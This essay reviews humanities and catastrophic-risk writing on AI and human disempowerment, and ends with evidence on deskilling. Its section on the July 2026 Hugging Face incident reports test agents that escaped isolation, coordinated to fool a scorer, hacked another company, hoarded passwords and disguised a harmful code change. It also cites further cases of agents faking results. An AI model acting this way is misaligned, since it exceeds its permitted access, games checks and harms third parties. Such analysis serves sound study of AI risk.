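*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) covers an outcome in which nobody dies. People remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. They might keep their parliaments and their right to overrule machines, yet change nothing by using them. The paper represents effective human agency as a value from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (a great deal of influence).

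Heidegger went much further. As Hecker reads him, concern for the survival of the species is itself an expression of the technological will to master everything, and anything people do in that spirit makes their situation worse. This explains why Heidegger had so little to say about extinction as an ethical problem. Hecker admits that Heidegger's view leads to an impasse. It is also hard to believe, because villagers can build a sea wall to avoid drowning without wanting to master the sea.

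Arendt and Anders shared much of Heidegger's criticism of technology but thought people had to act to prevent their own destruction. Anders put survival first, writing that after Hiroshima the basic moral question was no longer how we should live but whether we will live. So he comes closest among the humanities writers to rejecting the assumption, although he never thought survival was enough for a good life.

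These accounts and catastrophic-risk arguments do agree, but on less than it seems. A humanity that kept complete influence over its future could score 1, the maximum, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but if it used that influence to optimise every forest, school and friendship, Heidegger would think it had lost everything that mattered.

### Some losses cannot be reversed

Krook calls the decline of autonomy irrevocable, and Thomson fears that gene editing could remove people's capacity to find new meaning in things. Risk researchers also care about permanence, because their definition of an existential catastrophe depends on it.

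*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that dependence on AI could become permanent. In the model, people remain capable until the AI reaches about 0.85 on the model's capability scale, and then their ability collapses. The paper calls the result an absorbing state, the mathematical term for a state that a system never leaves. But it also describes recovery as prohibitively slow, requiring sustained practice over periods much longer than institutions plan for. Such a loss would be serious but not permanent. The 0.85 figure comes from the model's equations, not from a measurement of any society.

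*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter test, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Few losses of skill would meet it. Enthusiasts revived Hebrew in the nineteenth century, partly with the help of old books, after many centuries in which it had been nobody's everyday mother tongue. Li and Hu's reading of Heidegger, on which no outlook is ever final, is another reason to doubt that such losses are permanent. A loss of power seems more likely to last than a loss of skill, because whoever gained the power may prevent others from taking it back.

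### "Humanity" as a single subject

Anders wrote that humanity could be killed as a whole, and thought it absurd to divide the danger by social class. Bostrom addresses his rule of thumb to anyone who acts on behalf of humankind. Ali and Hayles object that referring to humanity as a whole hides who is speaking and who has already suffered.

Winner found the habit among social scientists too. He complained that studies of a new technology kept concluding that it might do astounding good or evil, and that it was now up to mankind to decide. "Poor mankind", he wrote, was still left with the responsibility. His objection is practical, since mankind has no institution through which to make that decision.

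In the dissertation, Hecker argues that existential-risk research tries to save humanity with a way of thinking that cannot make sense of what humanity is. If technical knowledge describes people as one more set of objects to improve, it is hard to say what about them deserves saving. This problem does not make preventing extinction pointless, since a firefighter can carry a child out of a burning house without a theory of childhood. But it becomes pressing when people propose to transform human beings and have to decide what must stay the same.

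The assumption that humanity shares a single fate holds if everyone dies, but it is less safe when the danger is loss of power, which can affect people very unequally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its measure of agency does not specify how influence is divided among people, so a world might score high even if a few people controlled it.

### Gradual disempowerment

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, most of whom work on AI safety, is one of the two works that come closest to joining the traditions. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly, though less obviously, because these systems have always needed human work and thought. If AI supplies the work and thought, the systems no longer depend on people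 in this way, which removes one reason they serve people well, and deliberate steering weakens too. The argument does not require AI to rebel or to improve in a sudden leap.

Employers pay workers because they need them, and firms make what those workers want to spend their wages on. If machines did the work, most people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what they want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws this path as a flowchart that ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive.

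Critics object that people could live on income from the machines, either as shareholders or through taxes. Defenders of the argument reply that dividends and benefits both depend on a state that enforces property rights and keeps paying. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing else to live on. However, pensioners in most democracies have some power over politicians because they vote.

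The argument about the economy therefore depends on the argument about the state. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who lives on oil revenue has less reason to listen to taxpayers, and a ruler must treat a crowd carefully if soldiers might refuse to fire on it. If software collected the taxes, wrote the rules and guarded the streets, elections might continue but have little effect. Jedlička summarises the end point as an effective, AI-governed bureaucracy with no means of democratic participation.

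Defenders often compare the people in this future to the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes that he has no say in spending. The comparison also counts against their argument, because the monarchy's loss of power looks more like a series of takeovers than a loss that nobody noticed. English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688 after another struggle with his opponents.

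The argument about culture is the most original of the three. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise sceptical set of rough notes, praises it. Until now, a culture could spread only if it kept its members alive and productive. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, have almost died out. If machines can do the work and pass on the ideas, a culture that harms people can survive, and one that teaches them to hand over their remaining powers could flourish. Critics answer that people with money will still pay for stories and companions that are good for them. But people learn what to want from their culture, so their choices as customers are a weak safeguard if machines have shaped their tastes.

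Kulveit and his co-authors add that the three kinds of loss reinforce one another. Firms that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and voters who have learned to admire AI decisions may not object. The same links could work in people's favour. People start with most of the money and all of the votes, and they could use either to protect the other. Showing that the links will work against people requires explaining which kind of power people would lose first, and why they would fail to use the power they still had.

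The most important objection is that somebody would probably still be in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* holds that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either need AI systems that work against their owners or end with power in the hands of a few people, who would keep their influence. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, makes a related point about AI that seizes power openly: showing that AI could become powerful does not yet show that people would be powerless. Defenders answer that large organisations already have more control over their nominal leaders than the reverse, and that an AI serving a ministry will put the ministry's budget and rules ahead of the minister. Some critics have reasonably asked for one concrete story in which every step is plausible and no human ends up with the power, since the argument describes tendencies more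 than events. The argument is much stronger as an account of how most people could lose influence than of how everyone could. For a voter whom no institution needs, it may make little difference whether a machine or a billionaire holds the power.

Jedlička objects that the account leaves out conflict. He accepts that it improves on stories of sudden takeover by including economics and politics, but notes that all the feedback it describes makes matters worse and that people in it slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause a "social singularity", an upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail. The mathematicians who have organised against AI companies are a small example of this.

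This criticism is fair, but the danger remains, and the timing of resistance matters more. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right about why institutions respond to people, then people will have the least power to resist when they most need to. Opposition would have to come early, when many of those who would benefit from it still have good jobs and see nothing to oppose.

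### Accumulative risk

Researchers usually treat AI's social harms, such as surveillance and misinformation, separately from its existential risks. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that these harms could add up to an existential risk. The usual "decisive" hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by one superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes its permanent collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which no single emission does much harm.

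She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER" after the first letters of its ingredients:

- Manipulation: faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals take over networks of household devices and attack power grids with them, and small laboratories use AI to design dangerous germs.
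- Surveillance and the erosion of trust: people censor themselves because somebody might be watching.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- Rights infringement: AI profiling singles people out unfairly, and they have little privacy left.

Then a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to believe their governments, so order does not return. Governments busy with their own crises can't help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

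Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex whole affect one another, to explain how the accumulative case differs from a takeover. In a takeover, a superintelligence could reach almost everything at once, and each resource it gained would help it gain the next, with nothing to check it. In the accumulative case, different AI systems each damage a few sectors. These disruptions interact, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

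She considers the objection that civilisations have often collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that spread everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but it is poor evidence that collapse would be permanent, because schools reopened and supply chains recovered within a few years. Most of the steps in her scenario are believable, but her final claim that the outcome would be "irreversible" needs a separate argument.

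Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic. She proposes a network of regulators who would each watch particular sectors and share their data, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. They would look for signs that society was nearing a critical threshold. She leaves others to set those thresholds, and until they do, it will be hard to tell a society close to collapse from one in temporary trouble.

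Her account gives critics like Gebru and Torres a reason to work with people who fear extinction, since both would want to reduce the same harms. But critics who accept the accumulative hypothesis must also accept that surveillance and lost jobs amount to an existential risk only because they help to bring about a collapse. Centuries of self-censorship in a society that kept functioning would not qualify, because there would be no triggering event. Kulveit and his co-authors are closer to the humanities here, because they think a calm and orderly world could already be an existential catastrophe.

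### Outcomes or ways of living

Kulveit and his co-authors object to disempowerment mainly because institutions would stop giving people what they want. Arendt objected to such a world for a different reason, arguing in *The Human Condition* (1958) that speaking and acting with others in public is part of a fully human life, whatever it produces.

Suppose two towns have equally good parks. In one, the residents argued about the design for a year, and some of them still aren't speaking to each other. In the other, software that knew everyone's tastes drew up a plan in an afternoon, and nobody complained. Someone who judges by outcomes should prefer the second town, because its residents spent much less time getting an equally good park. Arendt would say that they got their park without taking part in politics. The two could disagree even if both were right about the facts, so better forecasts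 would not resolve their disagreement.

Winner's idea of reverse adaptation is a problem for the first view. If people come to want whatever the software provides, their satisfaction is weak evidence that it serves them well. A defender of that view can reply that what counts is what people would want if they were well informed and had thought it over. But then people need occasions to think it over, such as an argument about a park.

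The division only partly follows disciplinary lines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that assessing human influence requires judging which forms of it matter. *Who's in Charge?* holds that deferring to a chatbot is not a problem in itself, whereas Vallor would worry about a person who deferred all day, even if the advice was excellent.

### Whether an obedient AI would remove the danger or complete it

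People who fear an AI takeover think an AI that reliably did what people asked would solve most of the problem, but Kulveit and his colleagues deny that it would be enough. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online discussion of their paper, the central question is whether people would still lose power if everyone had an AI that accepted correction and looked after its owner's interests.

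Sceptics think people would not lose their influence if AI assistants obeyed them, because an assistant that could detect the loss could tell its user what was going to happen and what to do about it, if asked. But an assistant that carries out people's wishes does not give them wisdom they lack. If someone preferred not to question their beliefs, an obedient assistant would leave those beliefs alone, and one that tried to make them wiser against their wishes would no longer be obedient. Obedience would remove the danger of a machine that seizes power, but it would not settle whose orders the machine follows, and many of the most powerful systems would serve companies and ministries instead of individuals.

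Vallor and Krook fear that obedient AI would worsen the danger they describe, because people have to keep practicing their skills when an assistant often fails but have no reason to when it works perfectly. Similarly, in the model in *The enrichment paradox*, occasional AI failures make people more capable. If so, an engineer who eliminated every fault would also eliminate the practice that keeps users able to manage without the AI.

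In the same model, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability, which suggests a compromise. A hospital could have software that never failed and still make its doctors read one scan in five by themselves. That might satisfy Vallor, at least with regard to the doctors' skill. Heidegger would probably have said that the hospital was then treating its doctors as equipment to be maintained, like its scanners.

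## Whether the danger requires machines with aims of their own

A perfectly obedient assistant has no aims except its user's. Many humanities authors think no machine could have aims at all, because it has no mind, body or world, and some conclude that AI itself cannot threaten anyone's survival. On this view, the danger comes entirely from what people do with machines and how relying on machines changes them.

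### From having no body to posing no threat

The first half of the argument comes from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a reader of Heidegger who began criticising AI research in the 1960s. Wolfendale (2026) explains Dreyfus's reasoning in *Geist in the machine*, an essay for Aeon. Researchers at the time gave machines explicit rules. With enough rules, a robot arm could make coffee in a laboratory, but it would fail in an ordinary kitchen, where the kettle is a different model and somebody has left a newspaper on the hob. Too many things might matter for anyone to write a rule about each. People cope because they can tell what matters. Dreyfus thought they could do this only because they have bodies, which shape what they can do, and needs, which make some goals more important than others. Without bodies and needs, he argued, machines would never match people.

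In her 2023 essay for BBC Science Focus, Vallor argued that feeling requires sense organs and a nervous system in constant contact with the surroundings. A language model has no contact with the world beyond the text it receives, so it has nothing to feel. She concluded that AI does not endanger human survival, "at least not for reasons involving machine sentience". She later described a language model as "dark inside", without any sense of its place in the world.

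Neither of them states the whole argument, but together their claims suggest this:

1. Only a being with a body and needs can understand the world.
2. AI systems have neither, so they understand nothing.
3. A system that understands nothing has no aims.
4. A system without aims is no threat in itself, whatever people may do with it.

Dreyfus's claim was about ability, and it has turned out to be a poor prediction. Language models have no bodily needs, yet they now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Machines have been slower to master kitchen work, as he might have expected. Vallor's claim is about feeling, which is much harder to test, and she may well be right.

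### Having experience and pursuing ends

Step 3 is the weak step because "aim" has two meanings. A thirsty hiker who looks for a stream feels the lack of water and cares about ending it. A heat-seeking missile has an aim only in the sense that it changes course when its target does. It feels nothing but can still destroy the target. Step 3 is plausible if aims are like the hiker's, but step 4 is true only if the system also lacks aims like the missile's.

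The psychologist William James drew a similar contrast in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they just press against it. Romeo moves towards Juliet, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James thought that reaching a fixed end by varying the means was the mark of a mind. A sceptic can reject that conclusion and still use the test. The catastrophic-risk argument requires machines that can vary their means in this way, but they do not have to feel anything about the end they pursue.

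People specify much less when they use AI than when they fire a missile. Somebody chose the missile's target, so a critic could say that the threat comes from whoever fired it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes AI agency as an arrangement in which a person sets a goal and some constraints, and the system works out the plans and sub-goals. The passenger in a driverless taxi names her destination but not each turn, and the car can't consult her before it brakes to avoid an accident. Anyone who delegates like this gives up the choice of means, and the system may choose means that nobody wanted. Training can also leave it pursuing an end that nobody intended. In the risk argument, a machine's "own" aims are those its makers and users did not mean it to have, whether or not it chose them freely or cares about them.

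Vallor agrees with the people she criticises more than her conclusion suggests. At a conference in September 2023, she challenged Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who warns about losing control to "superhuman" AI. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman just because it solved problems faster. Bengio interrupted to ask whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor points out that nobody calls cheetahs superhuman for outrunning people. She also says she agrees with Bengio about the danger of putting powerful, unreliable systems into defence and critical infrastructure. Such systems can be dangerous without being superhuman, so the quarrel is mostly about what to call them and how the name affects people's opinion of themselves.

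Vallor's description of language models as connected to the world only through text inputs no longer fits agents that use tools. These agents run programs, read the results and try something else, often on networked computers. Much of this still takes the form of text, but a written command can delete a database or move money, so a system's effects can reach well beyond the conversation. This does not refute what Vallor says about feeling, because a tool is not a sense organ.

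### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

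OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, with a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. It was written by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Its main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that agents wrote out before they acted.

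The trouble began with 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which OpenAI's models had never solved and which may have been impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Within hours, agents had worked out how to get correct answers by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers and fail them. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so this effort could not have improved the agents' scores.

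The agents easily pass James's test. When one approach failed, they tried others. They also divided the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed on parts of theirs. Other agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information the rest could use.

Some agents also gathered passwords and access that had no immediate use but might help the group later. This is a small example of the third step in the risk argument, that power is useful for almost any aim. Writers usually illustrate that step with a machine that resists being switched off, whereas some of these agents volunteered to stop. But in the argument, survival is only a means to an end, so an agent that has passed on what it learned has less need to keep running if others are pursuing the same end.

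The transcripts do not support an early suggestion in Fortune (2026) that the models did not know they were hacking and may not have considered it cheating. Wijk and colleagues found agents writing that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote it should not do unauthorised harm, but carried on after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

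None of this shows that the agents were conscious. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" on discovering the others, but a model trained on human writing can produce an exclamation whether or not it feels anything. There is also little sign of hostility. When the agents reasoned about disguising what they had done, their target was the scorer, not people. One agent did submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, according to METR (2026), but this was also part of the attempt to beat the test.

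The incident also fell far short of threatening human extinction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and they sometimes interfered with one another. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply once many of their runs had ended, though agents later broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure before an alert on 19 July led staff to intervene. OpenAI says that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach. It also found that the safeguards in its public product could make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that people could have stopped this attack with tools they already had.

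Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

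The incident was exceptional in scale but not unique. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Who is responsible

Critics of the "rogue AI" headlines accept that nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but deny that the machines' will explains it. Eryk Salvaggio's *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, lists what people had decided: they trained a model to find weaknesses, switched off its safeguards, gave it tasks with no known solution and no way to quit, left it an indirect route to the internet, and did not monitor it. Because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental model, Salvaggio thinks running a thousand agents can mean making the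 same mistake a thousand times. He calls the agents a "stochastic flock", after "stochastic parrots", the term the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors used for language models.

OpenAI's own account supports much of this. The training process had rewarded agents for cheating in increasingly elaborate ways. One of the company's teams had noticed the use of a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomy is "a convenient framing" for the company because it makes the models seem unstoppable and excuses the people who neglected basic precautions. Ann Dooms, a professor at the VUB in Brussels, likewise thinks that treating the agents as if they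 were human protects serious technical blunders from scrutiny.

The dispute over language intensified when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations" with "brave comrades". The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that the agents were only following their code, much as water runs downhill, according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). The economist Christian Catalini said that they were solving the problem researchers had repeatedly trained them on. Patel responded in an addendum, quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, that nobody could make sense of the behaviour without concepts such as intention and collaboration.

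Some of the words Patel uses to describe the agents are justified. Anyone who knew that the agents were trying to fool a scorer could have predicted much of what they did next. Calling them brave doesn't help predict anything more, and it implies that they felt fear. Seth's comparison with water, by contrast, attributes too little to the agents. Water never climbs a hill to reach a deeper valley on the other side, but some agents gave up their own chance of success so that the group would gain later.

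Catalini's explanation is probably correct, but it does not count against the catastrophic-risk argument, whose second step is that training can give systems aims that nobody intended. Finding the people responsible does not remove the danger either. If a dam bursts because its owner skipped inspections, the owner is to blame, but the people downstream still have to evacuate.

The critics' case is strongest on how to respond to the incident. Someone who examines human decisions, rather than just blaming a rogue machine, will look beyond faults in the machine and ask who gave it access, why it ran unwatched at a speed no person could follow, and who had the authority to stop it. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to treating agency solely as a property of an individual system. The incident supports their objection, since a single agent stuck on an impossible task could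 have done far less than hundreds that shared discoveries and used passwords people had left exposed.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues for keeping some control over agents on grounds of safety, privacy and security, which apply whether or not agents have minds. Salvaggio and the people who fear extinction could therefore support many of the same rules, but they would disagree about whether rules will be enough. The usual argument for catastrophe is that even careful people may fail to control much more capable systems. The July incident does not test that argument, because OpenAI was not careful enough. METR's other cases show that one company's carelessness is not the whole explanation, but Catalini could reply that competing companies have the same reason to cut corners.

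### Machines as equals

Wolfendale does not think the danger is that machines might acquire minds. He distinguishes agents, which pursue goals, from persons, who can also ask which goals to pursue. Most animals and some machines are agents. Following Immanuel Kant, he says that persons have autonomy because they can question their motives and live by laws they give themselves. G. W. F. Hegel added that people become free only in a community whose members hold one another to account and revise their principles when others show them to be wrong.

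By this standard, most of the agents at Hugging Face had too little autonomy. They went to extraordinary lengths for a test score without deciding whether it was worth the harm, and one dropped its objection as soon as another agent told it to go ahead. The agents that refused are harder to judge, because a transcript can't show whether they acted on a principle they had made their own, as Kantian autonomy requires, or on a habit left by training.

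Wolfendale fears a future full of capable machines that never question anything. He calls such a machine, which would satisfy people's preferences without changing them, "a slave so abject it masters us". The phrase recalls Hegel's story of a master who depends on his slave's work and gets recognition only from someone he does not respect. If people got their art, science and political advice from machines with no views of their own, they would lose the partners who might tell them they were wrong. Wolfendale therefore wants to build "artificial souls" and treat them as equals, so that machines could join people in pursuing truth, beauty and right. Vallor is closer to this view than her remarks about mindless machines suggest. She says a future with sentient machines that think with us could, in principle, be just as good as one without them.

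These equals might not need feelings. Seth argues in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that silicon machines are unlikely to be conscious. Patrick Tanguay, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *I tend to think that most fears about A.I. are best understood*, observes that this leaves open whether they could be autonomous persons. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, considers whether a being with no welfare to protect could still deserve respect for its choices. If it could, the difference between having experience and pursuing ends affects both what people owe to machines and what they should fear from them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) found the evidence that present systems have agency, self-awareness and an understanding of other minds surprisingly inconclusive.

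Other scholars reject the idea of partnership. Critics cited by the Oxford Internet Institute say that collaborators must have similar status and be capable of comparable moral responsibility, and that current systems do not qualify. Wolfendale could agree, since he is proposing something that does not exist yet. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay in the humanities journal nonsite.org, opposes personhood for AI. It responds to a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament suggested considering a special legal status for robots. Khlaaf's complaint would apply even more strongly to such a status, because a company could blame a legal person it had built.

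Freedom would not make machines safe either. Kant thought that free beings could knowingly choose evil, and a machine that set its own goals might choose terrible ones. People can hold one another to account partly because no individual is much stronger than everyone else together, but a mind that can run as thousands of copies might be. Seth also warns that people may be unable to turn off machines they have given rights, even if the machines act against human interests.

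Wolfendale replies to part of this fear by criticising researchers who assume that every agent maximises something. He says that people's preferences are incomplete and change over time, and that most of what people do does not optimise for anything. That is a fair description of people, and perhaps of future machines. But the agents in July broke into another company's systems even though they were far from perfect maximisers. They duplicated work, ignored one another's requests and pursued something they did not need.

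OpenAI now wants to train its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Wolfendale might call that better obedience rather than autonomy. Children also learn to follow rules before they can judge them, but nobody yet knows whether a machine trained this way would learn to judge its rules.

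## Evidence on whether people are losing skill and control of their choices

Vallor and Krook predict that people who hand tasks and decisions to machines will get worse at both, and Krook also expects them to lose control of their lives. Researchers can check parts of these predictions by comparing someone's work before and after she starts using AI, counting how often people let a chatbot decide for them, or measuring how far a machine can change their opinions.

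### Doctors who go back to working without AI

Some of the most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now draw a box around anything suspicious in the camera image. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly use such software perform without it.

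Four Polish centres began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, doctors used it on randomly selected patients, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth.

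*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and interpreted it cautiously. The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the software was introduced, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The two periods also fell in different seasons. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

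A Norwegian trial went further and followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted patients with a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide, which is less exact than counting those with adenomas but needs no laboratory test. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

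| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but this apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

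Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors have worked without the software for a while. They also cite an earlier finding that doctors' eyes move less across the picture while the software is running. A doctor used to waiting for the box may search less widely for a time even when no box will appear. If so, she has picked up a bad habit that she could break.

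But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it. If they paid it little attention, they would not have come to rely on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a real loss of skill. Their results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points, which is close to the Polish figure, to a rise of about two.

The Polish result, if real, counts against the compromise that *The enrichment paradox* suggests, in which people keep most of their ability by doing a fifth of their tasks unaided. The Polish doctors regularly worked without AI, and their detection rate still fell.

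Other studies found gains. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of training from differences in talent. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after the software arrived and found that their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

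### Students who write and study with AI

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on how much thinking one leaves to AI, summarises the results. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for the later problems that hasty code causes.

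The evidence that the effect persists is thin. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in the last session. Participants switched conditions in that session, so even fewer had gone from ChatGPT to writing alone. In a published comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) think the results allow a more conservative interpretation.

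Weak connectivity is also hard to interpret. Someone who divides with a calculator presumably uses less of her brain than someone who divides on paper, and Whitehead would have considered that progress. The finding about memory matters more to Vallor and Eisikovits. A student who can't recall her own argument probably hasn't thought it through, which is what they want essays to make students do. She has missed that practice, but this doesn't show that she has become less able to think.

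*PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of a much larger data set, 3.2 million interactions over ten years with a computer tutor that adapts to each student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT or avoid it, and the records don't show what any individual student did instead of studying. Still, the supervised questions measured a lasting decline in what students could do without help.

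*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), based on a survey of 299 science and technology students, suggests that such a loss could reinforce itself. Students who trust AI would give it more of their work, become less able to do that work alone, and so hand over even more. The study did not observe this cycle, but it did find that older students and those with more experience of AI were not automatically more careful users. This counts against Story's hope that people will learn the limits of language models for themselves.

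A group can also lose its understanding while its members keep their skills. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, the researcher Storey uses "cognitive debt" to describe a team of programmers losing its shared understanding of its own system. Each programmer may be as skilled as before and still be unable to repair it, as Forster's characters were when the Machine began to fail.

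*PAUSE* reports a result relevant to Vallor's claim that AI returns the patterns of the past. Novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an ordinary image search or no aid, and they often copied elements of the AI's pictures. The comparison with image search is useful because those designers also looked at existing pictures. Experienced designers might have treated Midjourney's suggestions more critically.

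### The International AI Safety Report on autonomy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, treats such findings as signs of a risk to human autonomy. It warns that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and memory, according to Computer Weekly. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

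Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the review cites the fall in doctors' detection rates and notes that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users. Inside Privacy gives the fall as 6%, which greatly understates it, because the rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth of its original level. The review appeared in February 2026, four months before the Norwegian trial.

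The review mostly describes a loss of competence. Competence matters to autonomy because people need it to carry out their choices and to notice bad advice, but someone can lose competence without losing autonomy. A doctor who misses an adenoma, for example, may still govern her life by her own values.

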